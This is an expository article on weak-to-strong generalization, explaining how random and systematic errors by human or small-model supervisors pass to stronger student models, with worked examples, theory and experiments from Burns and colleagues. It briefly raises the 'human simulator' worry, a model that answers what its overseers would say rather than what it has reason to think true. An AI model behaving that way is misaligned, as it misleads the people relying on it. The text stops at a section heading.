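# How predictable human supervisors' errors are, and why students learn predictable errors

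## Supervisors, students and the kinds of error a supervisor can make

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgment to shape what their models do. People label examples ("spam" or "not spam") or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels or earn high ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known procedure based on ratings, raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whoever supplies the labels or ratings is the *supervisor*, whether a person, a group of people or another model. The model that learns from those labels or ratings is the *student*.

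A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes an *independent* error. Errors like this are unrelated to the content of the question or to other raters' mistakes, so nobody could predict where the next one will fall. A rater who believes something false about medicine, and approves every answer that repeats it, makes *systematic* errors. These recur on a recognizable kind of question, so an observer who has seen enough of them can predict the rest. A student can learn this pattern too, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many labels.

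### When the student knows more than the supervisor

In ordinary machine learning, the labels come from people who do the task better than the model. That assumption is less safe for large language models, which go through pretraining, a long phase of learning to predict text, before anyone shows them a label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, argues that a model that has learned to write complicated programs should also have some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked for. On this view, the supervisor's labels only have to bring out a skill the model already has. Here, a student's knowledge means how accurate it becomes when a developer trains it on correct labels.

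Such a student, trained on faulty labels, may perform better than its supervisor or about as well. Researchers call the first outcome *weak-to-strong generalization*. The training objective rewards matching the labels, errors included, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data a student fitted to the labels should end up imitating them perfectly. In practice, training is short and labels are limited, so what the student learned in pretraining can still affect its answers. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports experiments in which well-pretrained models soon outperformed their supervisor, while models whose pretraining did not suit the task did poorly even with an informative supervisor.

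The student's advantage can also disappear. When Burns and colleagues trained reward models with a large gap in size between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to drop before it had gone through the data once. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the best result comes at an intermediate number of supervisor-labeled examples. The paper also cites experiments with language models in which adding more such examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the student had far more capacity. According to earlier theory summarized in *Trust Functions* (2026), supervisor errors carry over to the student unless the structure of the data lets the student reliably correct them.

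### A small model in the place of the human

A direct test would need a task on which the model outdoes its human raters and for which someone nonetheless holds the correct answers. Burns and colleagues avoided the difficulty by putting a small model in the human's place. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those imperfect labels. Finally they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling, meaning the accuracy it can reach when nothing is wrong with the supervision. Their main yardstick is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

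PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as it would have with correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means that it does no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also measured *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test questions on which the student gives the supervisor's answer, right or wrong.

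If a supervisor answers 70 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, the ceiling is 90, and the student gets 80, then PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Suppose the student gives the supervisor's answer on 66 of the 70 questions the supervisor got right and on 16 of the 30 it got wrong. The student is correct on those 66 and on the 14 where it departs from a wrong answer, for a total of 80. Agreement is 66 + 16 = 82%. Even without checking individual questions, we know that at least 12 of the 82 shared answers must be errors, because the supervisor was right only 70 times. Burns and colleagues found this sign of copying with plain fine-tuning. Agreement was high on every task and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, although larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

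PGR alone does not show whether a student copied its supervisor. A student that copies every answer has a PGR of 0. On a set of 100 questions, so does a student that corrects ten of the supervisor's errors and gets ten of its right answers wrong, although it agrees with the supervisor on only 80% of the questions.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language benchmarks, plain fine-tuning gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On the task nearest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training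 term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

Newer scores are much higher in at least one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion in judging chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, then reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, two tasks held back from the search. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that one of the methods brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The automated researchers could also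 submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, and computing that score requires an answer key. The result is therefore good evidence that the larger Qwen model had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a supervisor without an answer key could elicit it.

Small models may also be an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human judgment very well, whereas their own students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model. This problem, which they call *imitation saliency*, would make copying look rarer in the experiment than it will be with human supervisors.

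### Three kinds of label error

Statisticians sort label errors by what the chance of an error depends on.

In the simplest kind of error, every item has the same chance of getting a wrong label. For example, someone sorting e-mail into spam and not spam might hit the wrong key one time in twenty, whatever the message. With K classes and an error rate δ, the label is correct with probability 1 − δ, and each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1) (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*).

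The chance of an error may instead depend on the true class. A volunteer who sorts animal photographs might label one wolf in five as a husky but hardly ever mislabel a cow. A table with one row per true class describes this volunteer's errors completely, because every wolf is equally likely to be mislabeled. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), such errors usually arise because classes look similar, and they are usually found in crowdsourced image labeling.

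In the last kind of error, the chance of a mistake depends on the content of the item itself. Someone typing in handwritten numbers reads most 4s correctly but mistakes a 4 for a 9 when its open top has closed up. Islam and colleagues produce such errors on purpose. They add visual noise that thickens a digit's strokes until the gap fills in, and observe how the labels change. The standard professional example is the misdiagnosis of difficult medical images.

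The names for these kinds of error mean different things in different papers. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) calls them noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random". *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) counts content-dependent errors as "at random" as long as chance still plays a part, and reserves "not at random" for an adversary who picks the wrong labels. It is therefore safer to state what an error depends on than to use these names.

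Content-dependent error also covers very different situations. A blurred photograph makes mistakes more likely without determining what the labeler will write, whereas a false belief determines both whether the labeler errs and what they write. Much of the theory deals with the milder situation. Under what Diochnos describes as Massart noise, the chance of error may vary from item to item but stays below one half, so the correct label is always the more likely one. A supervisor with a false belief violates this condition because the wrong label is nearly certain on the questions the belief affects. Diochnos mentions a similar failure when an earlier model produces the labels, since the model may be biased on some part of the domain and wrong there more than half the time.

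For human labelers in particular, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from psychometrics and split the error that labeler *i* makes on item *j* at occasion *t* into three terms:

ε(i,j,t) = β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ the stable tendency of the labeler, and σ the effect of momentary factors such as fatigue or distraction. The paper illustrates the terms with fact-checking. A labeler without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again when asked a second time (ρ). A labeler who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is labels that claim correctly once and incorrectly once (σ). An ambiguous sentence can lead even careful labelers to make mistakes (β). Under the formula, a *shared misconception*, a systematic error that most labelers make on the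 same questions, would be counted in β, so the item would look difficult when the labelers are simply wrong about it.

### Two supervisors who are right 80% of the time

Suppose two supervisors answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medicine, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Two hundred of the questions ask whether an antibiotic will cure some viral illness, and the correct answer is always "no" because antibiotics act on bacteria. One supervisor knows every answer but carelessly presses the wrong key one time in five. The other never presses the wrong key and knows the answers to all but the 200 antibiotic questions, because she believes that antibiotics cure viral illnesses.

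| Questions | Careless supervisor | Misinformed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 on antibiotics and viral illness | about 160 right | 0 right |
| 800 on other matters | about 640 right | 800 right |
| All 1,000 | about 800 right | 800 right |

The psychologist James Reason distinguished *slips*, in which a person knows what to do but does it wrong, from *mistakes*, in which the person's knowledge is wrong or incomplete. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) applies the distinction to labeling. The careless supervisor makes only slips and the misinformed one makes only mistakes, but both are 80% accurate.

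Some of the usual quality checks make matters worse. If both supervisors label the whole set twice, the careless one repeats her answer on about 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the misinformed one on all of them, so a manager who selects for consistency keeps the misinformed supervisor. Breaking the errors down by correct answer helps only a little. The misinformed supervisor errs on 200 of the 500 questions where "no" is correct and on none of the others, which looks like a general leaning towards "yes". To find the false belief, someone has to think of sorting the questions by topic. Social scientists who use language models to label text face the same difficulty. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), conclusions can be distorted even when accuracy and agreement between raters are high.

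A supervisor's accuracy does not determine how much error the student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simplified student that fits a linear function under squared error. In their main case, the student's error is the error it would make even with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error does not affect the student's. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Language models are not linear learners, so these numbers do not transfer to them, but the result shows that no general rule can predict a student's error from the size of the supervisor's error alone.

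### The worst case

In the *worst case* the student reproduces every error of its supervisor. Agreement is 100%, the student's accuracy equals the supervisor's, and PGR is 0. Whatever else the student learned in pretraining has no effect on its answers. A student of the misinformed supervisor would recommend antibiotics for influenza even if its pretraining text included a shelf of textbooks that advise against it. Burns and colleagues connect this outcome with an older worry in alignment research, the *human simulator*: a model that answers what a human would say instead of what it has reason to think true. (Lower scores than 0 are possible. One of the automated researchers' methods made matters worse on code. The worst case is the worst as regards copying.)

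The worst case, in which a student reproduces all of its supervisor's errors, cannot occur on new questions with the careless supervisor, because her errors there follow no rule. A student that answers every question correctly agrees with her about 80% of the time, and no other student can expect to agree with her more often. A student can agree with the misinformed supervisor on every question by learning one false rule about antibiotics.

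Real supervisors are a mixture of the two. How close human oversight comes to the worst case therefore depends on how much of human error is predictable, and on how readily a capable student learns the predictable errors when they conflict with what it learned in pretraining.

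## Why random errors cancel in training and patterned errors are learned

A student that learns from many labels at once tends towards the most common label for each kind of question, so whether it copies its supervisor's errors depends partly on how common those errors are within each kind.

### Three supervisors who are right 80% of the time

Suppose a large set of yes-or-no medical questions is divided into 1,000 topics of equal size, and all questions on a topic have the same correct answer. The antibiotic questions from the previous section would be one topic. A simple student answers each new question with the label its supervisor gave most often to the training questions on the same topic. If every label were correct, the student would get every question right, so the ceiling is 100%.

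The careless supervisor from the previous section presses the wrong key on 20% of questions, whatever the topic. If the student has seen one labeled question per topic, it answers about 80% of new questions correctly. The most common label is correct in about 94% of topics with five labels per topic, about 99% with eleven, and more than 99.9% with 25.

The misinformed supervisor now holds false beliefs about 200 of the topics, mislabels every question in them and makes no other errors. However many labels the developer collects, the most common label in those topics is wrong, and the student's accuracy stays at 80%.

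A mixed supervisor holds false beliefs about 100 of 1,000 topics and presses the wrong key on one in nine questions about the other 900. She too is right 80% of the time (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8). With enough labels, her student gets those 900 topics right and reaches 90% accuracy.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy with many labels | PGR | Student-supervisor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
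| Careless | 80% | nearly 100% | about 1 | about 80% |
| Mixed | 80% | 90% | 0.5 | about 90% |
| Misinformed | 80% | 80% | 0 | 100% |

For this student, PGR is the share of the supervisor's errors that are random. That share is 100% for the careless supervisor, 50% for the mixed one and 0% for the misinformed one.

Patterned errors do not always harm the student. Suppose a supervisor finds half of the topics hard and mislabels 40% of the questions in them. She is right 80% of the time overall, and an observer could soon tell which topics she finds hard. But the correct label is still more common in every topic, so the student approaches 100% accuracy. Now suppose she mislabels 60% of the questions in a third of the topics. Her accuracy is again 80%, but the student learns her usual error in those topics, gets every question in them wrong, and ends at about 67%. It is less accurate than its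 supervisor, with a PGR of about −0.67.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) proves a general version of this for tasks with two classes. If the chance of a wrong label depends on the item but not on its true class, and stays below one half for every item, then the best possible predictor of the supervisor's labels is also the best possible predictor of the truth. When every item has the same error rate ρ, a student that falls short of this predictor by some amount on the labels falls short of it on the truth by at most that amount divided by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ at 20%, a student that is three percentage points worse on the labels is at most five points worse on the truth. With ρ at 45%, the limit rises to thirty points.

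Random errors cancel only if the student pools labels. The real method closest to the simple student above is nearest-neighbor classification, which labels a new item by a vote among the most similar training items. In *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) prove that when each label has the same chance of being flipped, the method approaches the error rate it would reach with correct labels, as long as the number of voters grows with the data but remains a small fraction of it. A version that uses only the single most similar item does not. On a task with no inherent ambiguity and 20% of labels flipped, its error rate remains 20% even with unlimited data. Its PGR is 0, but it agrees with its supervisor on only about 68% of new questions, because its errors come from random flips in its training labels and not from the supervisor's errors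 on those questions.

Some methods lose accuracy even when labels are flipped at random. Cannings and colleagues simulated a task in which one class was nine times as common as the other and flipped 30% of the labels, so about four in five of the items labeled as the rare class belonged to the common one. Nearest-neighbor voting and a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest margin between two classes) still came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7%, as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which summarizes each class by its average and its frequency, did not.

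### When correct neighbors outvote a wrong label

These results assume that the errors are at least partly random. If the supervisor is a model or a fixed rule, its errors are not random, because the same input always receives the same label. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that the usual theory of noisy labels does not fit this case, and offer another explanation of why students still correct some of the errors. They call this effect *pseudolabel correction*, where a pseudolabel is a label from a fallible model or rule.

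Their example is a crude rule that labels a movie review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that treats the two sentences as near-equivalents has to give them the same answer, so it can match only one of the labels. If the mislabeled sentence has many such neighbors with correct labels, repeating the error means mislabeling all of them. The student then matches more labels overall by correcting the error, even though training rewards it only for matching labels.

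Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Every input has a neighborhood, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases, and a student is *robust* on an input if it gives the same answer throughout the neighborhood. A number c, the *expansion*, measures how well correct and incorrect labels mix. Any sufficiently large group of correctly labeled inputs must have neighbors among the mislabeled ones, and these neighbors must make up at least c times as large a share of the mislabeled inputs as the group does of the correctly labeled ones. If the supervisor's error rate is α, below one half, and the student is robust everywhere, then under some further conditions

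student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose that α is 20% and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. Without any mixing (c = 0), the bound is 40%, because the student may have rejected only correct labels and kept every wrong one. With c = 1, the bound is 10%. In this case, the theorem guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor once c is above two thirds.

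In the medical example, a question's neighbors are the other questions on its topic. The careless supervisor's errors are scattered among correct labels. When the misinformed supervisor mislabels a question, she also mislabels all of its neighbors, so c is 0 and the theorem gives only the trivial bound. A student can reproduce her errors and still be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

Which inputs count as neighbors depends on how the student represents them. Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees a review only as a list of word counts. It can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the rule on every labeled review, and learn nothing else. They then trained a student on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model assigns so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. This student could not match the rule exactly. On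 negative reviews that contained one of the rule's words, measured expansion was 0.85. The rule mislabeled 11% of these reviews, and the student's error rate was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, expansion was only 0.50, and the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The test covers one dataset and one rule, and expansion was estimated with a heuristic search, but the student did correct the rule's errors where the theory predicts it.

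*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces the mixing to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The student can learn from these examples how the harder pattern relates to the label, then use that pattern where the supervisor's is missing or misleading.

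### The part of an error that the student can represent

Suppose a rater marks exam essays on a numerical scale. She gives too many marks to long essays and too few to short ones, and she also favors neat handwriting. The student learns to predict her marks from typed copies. It can tell how long each essay is, and longer essays get higher marks in every batch, so it learns the length bonus. If neat writers' essays are no better or longer than others', nothing in the typed copies predicts the handwriting bonus, so that bonus averages out.

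The same split lies behind the result of Li and Cai for linear students. With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps.

1. The supervisor's label is the correct value plus an error, and the error splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they cannot. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the supervisor's total error.
2. Fitting the labels keeps whatever the features can express. The student therefore ends up with the expressible part of the truth plus the expressible part of the error.
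3. Compared with the truth, the student is missing whatever part of the truth its features cannot express. This is its *floor*, the error it would make even with correct labels. The expressible part of the supervisor's error comes on top.

In symbols:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = floor + inherited part

student's gain over the supervisor = filtered part − floor

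The essays also illustrate the two cases from the previous section, in which supervisors with equal error produce students with different error. Suppose the correct mark depends partly on diagrams that the typed copies leave out, which gives the student's error a floor of 2. If handwriting accounts for 4 of the rater's 5 units of error and length for 1, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, and it marks better than the rater. If length accounts for 4 and handwriting for 1, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it marks worse. From the floor of 2 and the rater's error of 5 alone, Li and Cai's result shows only that the student's error is between 2 and 7.

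An earlier result by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relates the gain to something a developer can observe. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor's labels, after it has fitted them as well as it can, the *misfit*. If the truth is among the functions the student can express, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

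The proof is geometric. Each possible way of marking the essays is a point, and the squared distance between two points is their mean squared disagreement. The functions the student can express form a convex region, meaning that a blend of any two points in the region is also in it. Training picks the point in the region closest to the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the truth, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the region and end closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been the closest point. The square of the side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit between student and supervisor.

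Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and for a truth slightly outside the student's region. This version has extra terms that shrink as the data grow and the student improves. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the relation to classification. Because real networks do not usually form a convex region, the paper uses a blend of k models as the student, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

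Calculating the student's gain over its supervisor from the misfit between them, without an answer key, relies on the assumption that the student can express the truth. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisor's outputs are the same, the student's outputs are the same, and only the truth differs. In one situation the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. A developer could not tell the two situations apart with any amount of unlabeled data.

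The formula also explains why a more capable student can do worse. If the student gets the original scripts, with diagrams and handwriting, instead of the typed copies, its floor drops from 2 to 0, because it can now express everything that belongs in a correct mark. But it can also express everything that the rater gets wrong, so it inherits all 5 units of her error. In the case where handwriting accounted for most of her error, the student's error rises from 3 to 5. This is the worst case, with no misfit and no gain. The added capability would have helped if the labels had been correct.

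### Prior knowledge and the evidence in the labels

In the linear account, the student has no opinion about the task before it sees the labels. A pretrained language model does have something like one, since it has already learned a good deal about medicine from text. The following illustration, with invented numbers, treats the student as an ideal reasoner who weighs two explanations of the labels:

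- *Truth plus noise*: the supervisor gives the correct answer, except that 20% of her labels are flipped at random.
- *Supervisor model*: the labels follow a detailed account of what this supervisor believes, which mispredicts 5% of them.

Each label shifts the odds between the supervisor model and truth plus noise. When the supervisor makes an error that the supervisor model predicted, the odds move towards that model by a factor of 4.75, because it gave the label a probability of 0.95 and truth plus noise gave it 0.2. When she gives a correct label that both explanations predicted, the odds move the same way by a factor of only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. When she gives a correct label where the supervisor model predicted an error, the odds move towards truth plus noise by a factor of 16.

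Statisticians add up the logarithms of such factors, in units called nats. Averaged over all labels, the supervisor model gains

(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) − (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ −0.20 + 0.50 = 0.30 nats per label

After 100 labels, this comes to about 30 nats, enough to cancel prior odds of e^30 to 1 (roughly ten trillion to one) in favor of the truth. An ideal reasoner who started with those odds that the labels were meant to be correct answers would be undecided after 100 labels and convinced of the opposite soon afterwards.

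The result depends heavily on how well the supervisor model predicts the labels.

| Labels that the supervisor model mispredicts | Gain per label (nats) | Labels needed to overcome prior odds of e^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 0.18 | about 170 |
| 5% | 0.30 | about 100 |
| 0% | 0.50 | about 60 |

The careless supervisor belongs in the 20% row, because a model of her predicts her labels no better than the correct answers do. The mixed supervisor belongs in the 10% row and the misinformed one in the 0% row.

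Fine-tuning a neural network differs from weighing explanations in this way, and a real model's prior odds might be far from e^30. But in both cases, the prior is fixed before training starts, while the evidence for the supervisor model increases with every label. Prior knowledge can therefore delay the copying of predictable errors for a long time, but not indefinitely.

### Why unlimited data leads to the worst case

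Burns and colleagues remark that a student with unlimited data should end up imitating its labels perfectly. This holds in their experiments because their supervisor was a small model, which gives a fixed answer to each question. All of its errors are therefore predictable in principle, and a large enough student trained on enough labels can reproduce them. A human supervisor makes random slips as well as predictable errors. With unlimited data, a flexible student converges on the best possible predictor of the human's labels, which leaves out the slips but reproduces the errors caused by every false belief.

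In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit in a different way. They prove that, for classifiers that never assign a probability of exactly zero, the student's gain over its supervisor cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement, and as it approaches zero, so does the largest possible gain. If the developer continues far enough, training therefore removes the gain it was meant to produce.

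In practice, developers stop well short of this limit, and each of the usual reasons for stopping can work in the student's favor.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* explains why an intermediate number of labels can be best even for a student with exactly the supervisor's capacity and no other restraint. A linear student trained on m examples can adjust its weights in only m independent directions, so it cannot fully reproduce the supervisor. With the right m, the student learns more of the supervisor's signal than of its noise. If m is too small, it loses the signal as well, and if m is too large, it learns the noise. When the student is limited by its size instead of the number of labels, adding labels only helps.

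*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies early stopping in networks where only the last layer learns. The student learns the strong components of the task before it picks up the supervisor's random peculiarities, so stopping training between the two produces a student that is better than its supervisor. If the task has a component that the supervisor had no capacity to learn, no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor. The analysis assumes an infinitely wide student with no pretraining, so the student has no other way to learn what the supervisor's labels lack.

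Ridge regression, the most common form of regularization, penalizes large weights and so pulls the student towards a simpler function. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a penalty on the student can make up for a supervisor that fitted noise because its own penalty was too small. If the supervisor's penalty was already optimal or too large, a student with the same kind of penalty never does better, because it only simplifies further a function that was already simple enough or too simple. A student whose penalty suits the task better, for example because of its pretraining, can outperform even a supervisor with the best ordinary ridge penalty. Their last model, which comes closest to the case of a knowledgeable student, uses a task with an easy part that the supervisor can teach and a hard part that it cannot learn. A student that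 learned the hard part in pretraining keeps it while learning the easy part from the supervisor's labels.

A restraint on the student occasionally even cancels a patterned error. Li and Cai give the example of a student whose training halves every value it learns. If the correct value is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, this student answers 1, but if the label had been correct, it would have answered one half. This cancellation is luck, and a developer who cannot tell which way the supervisor errs cannot count on it.

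All three restraints favor whatever the student learns first or with the smallest change to its weights. They filter out errors that are complicated for the student, such as a small model's idiosyncrasies, but they don't protect against an error that is as simple as the truth. "Antibiotics cure viral illnesses" is one short rule, and a student could learn it as early in training, and with as small a change to its weights, as the correct rule. In that case, only pretraining favors the correct rule.

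Early stopping also requires a developer to know when to stop. To measure how much the best choice would help, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step where the student scored highest against the correct answers, which they describe as cheating. PGR was then about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training on the language benchmarks, and about 5 points higher on the reward-modeling task. When nobody has the correct answers, a developer can only pick the step that looks best according to the supervisor's labels. On the language benchmarks, this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than the best choice did.

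## Experiments that fix the error rate and change the pattern of errors

If the theory is right, equally accurate supervisors can produce students with very different accuracy, depending on which questions the supervisors get wrong. To test this, an experimenter can take correct labels, make a fixed share of them wrong in several different ways, and train the same student on each version. Burns and colleagues reported such experiments in an appendix to their 2023 paper, and other groups have since run related ones.

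### Supervisors that the student can imitate exactly

SciQ is a set of science questions, each with an answer that a model has to judge correct or incorrect. Burns and colleagues ran these questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. They then trained *linear probes* on these features. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features and leaves the model unchanged.

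The supervisors were probes that used only the first k features, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student can therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

The student hardly improved on its supervisors. It agreed with them much more often than they were correct, so it had copied many of their errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

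They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the new labels were as accurate as the supervisors' had been. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding various amounts of random noise to the labels of the 300-feature probe. The student's accuracy ended up close to the probe's accuracy without the noise. It filtered out the flips and kept most of the probe's own errors, much as the mixed supervisor's student did in the medical example.

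A formula in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) shows how quickly the random part disappears. It applies to a linear student with d weights that learns numerical labels from n examples:

student's error = systematic part + τ² × d / (n − d − 1)

Here τ² is the variance of the supervisor's random errors. If the student has 1,000 weights, the random part is about a twelfth of τ² with 13,000 labels and less than a hundredth of τ² with 130,000. The systematic part is the same for any number of labels. Because SciQ has yes-or-no labels, the formula describes the probe experiment only loosely.

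The result for random flips was unsurprising in 2023 because Rolnick and colleagues had shown in 2017 that image classifiers can learn from data in which randomly labeled examples far outnumber correctly labeled ones. Suppose every picture of a handwritten digit appears once with its correct label and twenty times with a label drawn at random from the ten digits. Each digit comes up about twice among the random labels, so the correct digit appears about three times in all and is still the most common label.

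This tolerance has limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a language model on about 1,200 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching an answer key that had been partly corrupted at random. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer. The corruption changed each affected answer by a random amount, so the model probably seldom produced the wrong number, and most of the corrupted problems gave it no reward instead of rewarding an error.

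### Six patterns with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues also returned to their usual language benchmarks and made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same accuracy as a particular weak model. One set came from the weak model. They made each of the others by flipping a chosen subset of the correct labels. Two of the error patterns depend on the *ceiling model*, the large model after training on correct labels.

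| Pattern | Questions with wrong labels | What a student has to learn to reproduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the small model got wrong | The small model's peculiarities |
| Random | A random selection | There is no rule to learn |
| Longest prompt | Those with the most characters | Reverse the answer if the question is long |
| Shortest prompt | Those with the fewest characters | Reverse the answer if the question is short |
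| Unsure | Those on which the ceiling model was least confident | Reverse the answer when unsure |
| Confidently right | Those the ceiling model got right with the most confidence | Reverse the answer when sure |

PGR varied widely between the error patterns, although the labels were equally accurate. When trained on the weak model's labels, the student often improved for a while and then began to learn the weak model's errors. With the longest-prompt labels, it overfitted much faster. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the correct answers but could not learn the errors.

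The longest-prompt pattern shows why prior knowledge can be a weak defense against learning a supervisor's errors. A question's length is easy to detect, and a single rule accounts for every wrong label. To follow the rule, a student has to work out the correct answer and then reverse it, so knowing the subject helps it reproduce the errors.

A shared misconception could produce something like the confidently-right pattern, though the pattern looks contrived and Burns and colleagues included it as a kind of adversarial bias. For example, textbooks explain at length that antibiotics do not cure influenza, so a well-read model may be sure of the answer on exactly the questions where a misinformed supervisor is wrong. The unsure pattern resembles the errors of a supervisor who struggles with the same questions as the student.

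In a separate trial, Burns and colleagues added random noise to a weak model's labels to see if this would help the student. The noise made the labels harder for the student to reproduce, especially early in training, but did not improve its final accuracy. This agrees with the probe experiment, in which the student removed the added noise and kept the original errors.

Weak supervisors often do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. To study this pattern without wrong labels, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correctly labeled easy examples. In chess, they used puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle. Compared with the same models without this training, the trained models did better on the average puzzle but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2,000 or more.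 On the language benchmarks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder ones. Training only on easy examples can therefore hold a student back even when every label is correct.

### The supervisor's label in the prompt

In the last experiment in the appendix, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence that presented "correct" or "incorrect" as the writer's opinion, and then asked what the student thought. The student only had to repeat that verdict to match the supervisor's labels. The supervisor and its errors stayed the same.

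The average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence raised it only to 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

This is almost exactly the worst case. The students had the same pretraining as before, and once copying was easy enough, their knowledge of the questions made no difference on average. But the setup makes even random errors predictable. If the careless supervisor's verdicts appeared in the prompts, a student could copy her slips too, even on new questions. The experiment therefore gives a limit for a student that can predict its supervisor perfectly. It does not show how close a student would come to that limit if it had to guess a human supervisor's answers.

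### Larger students copied fewer errors

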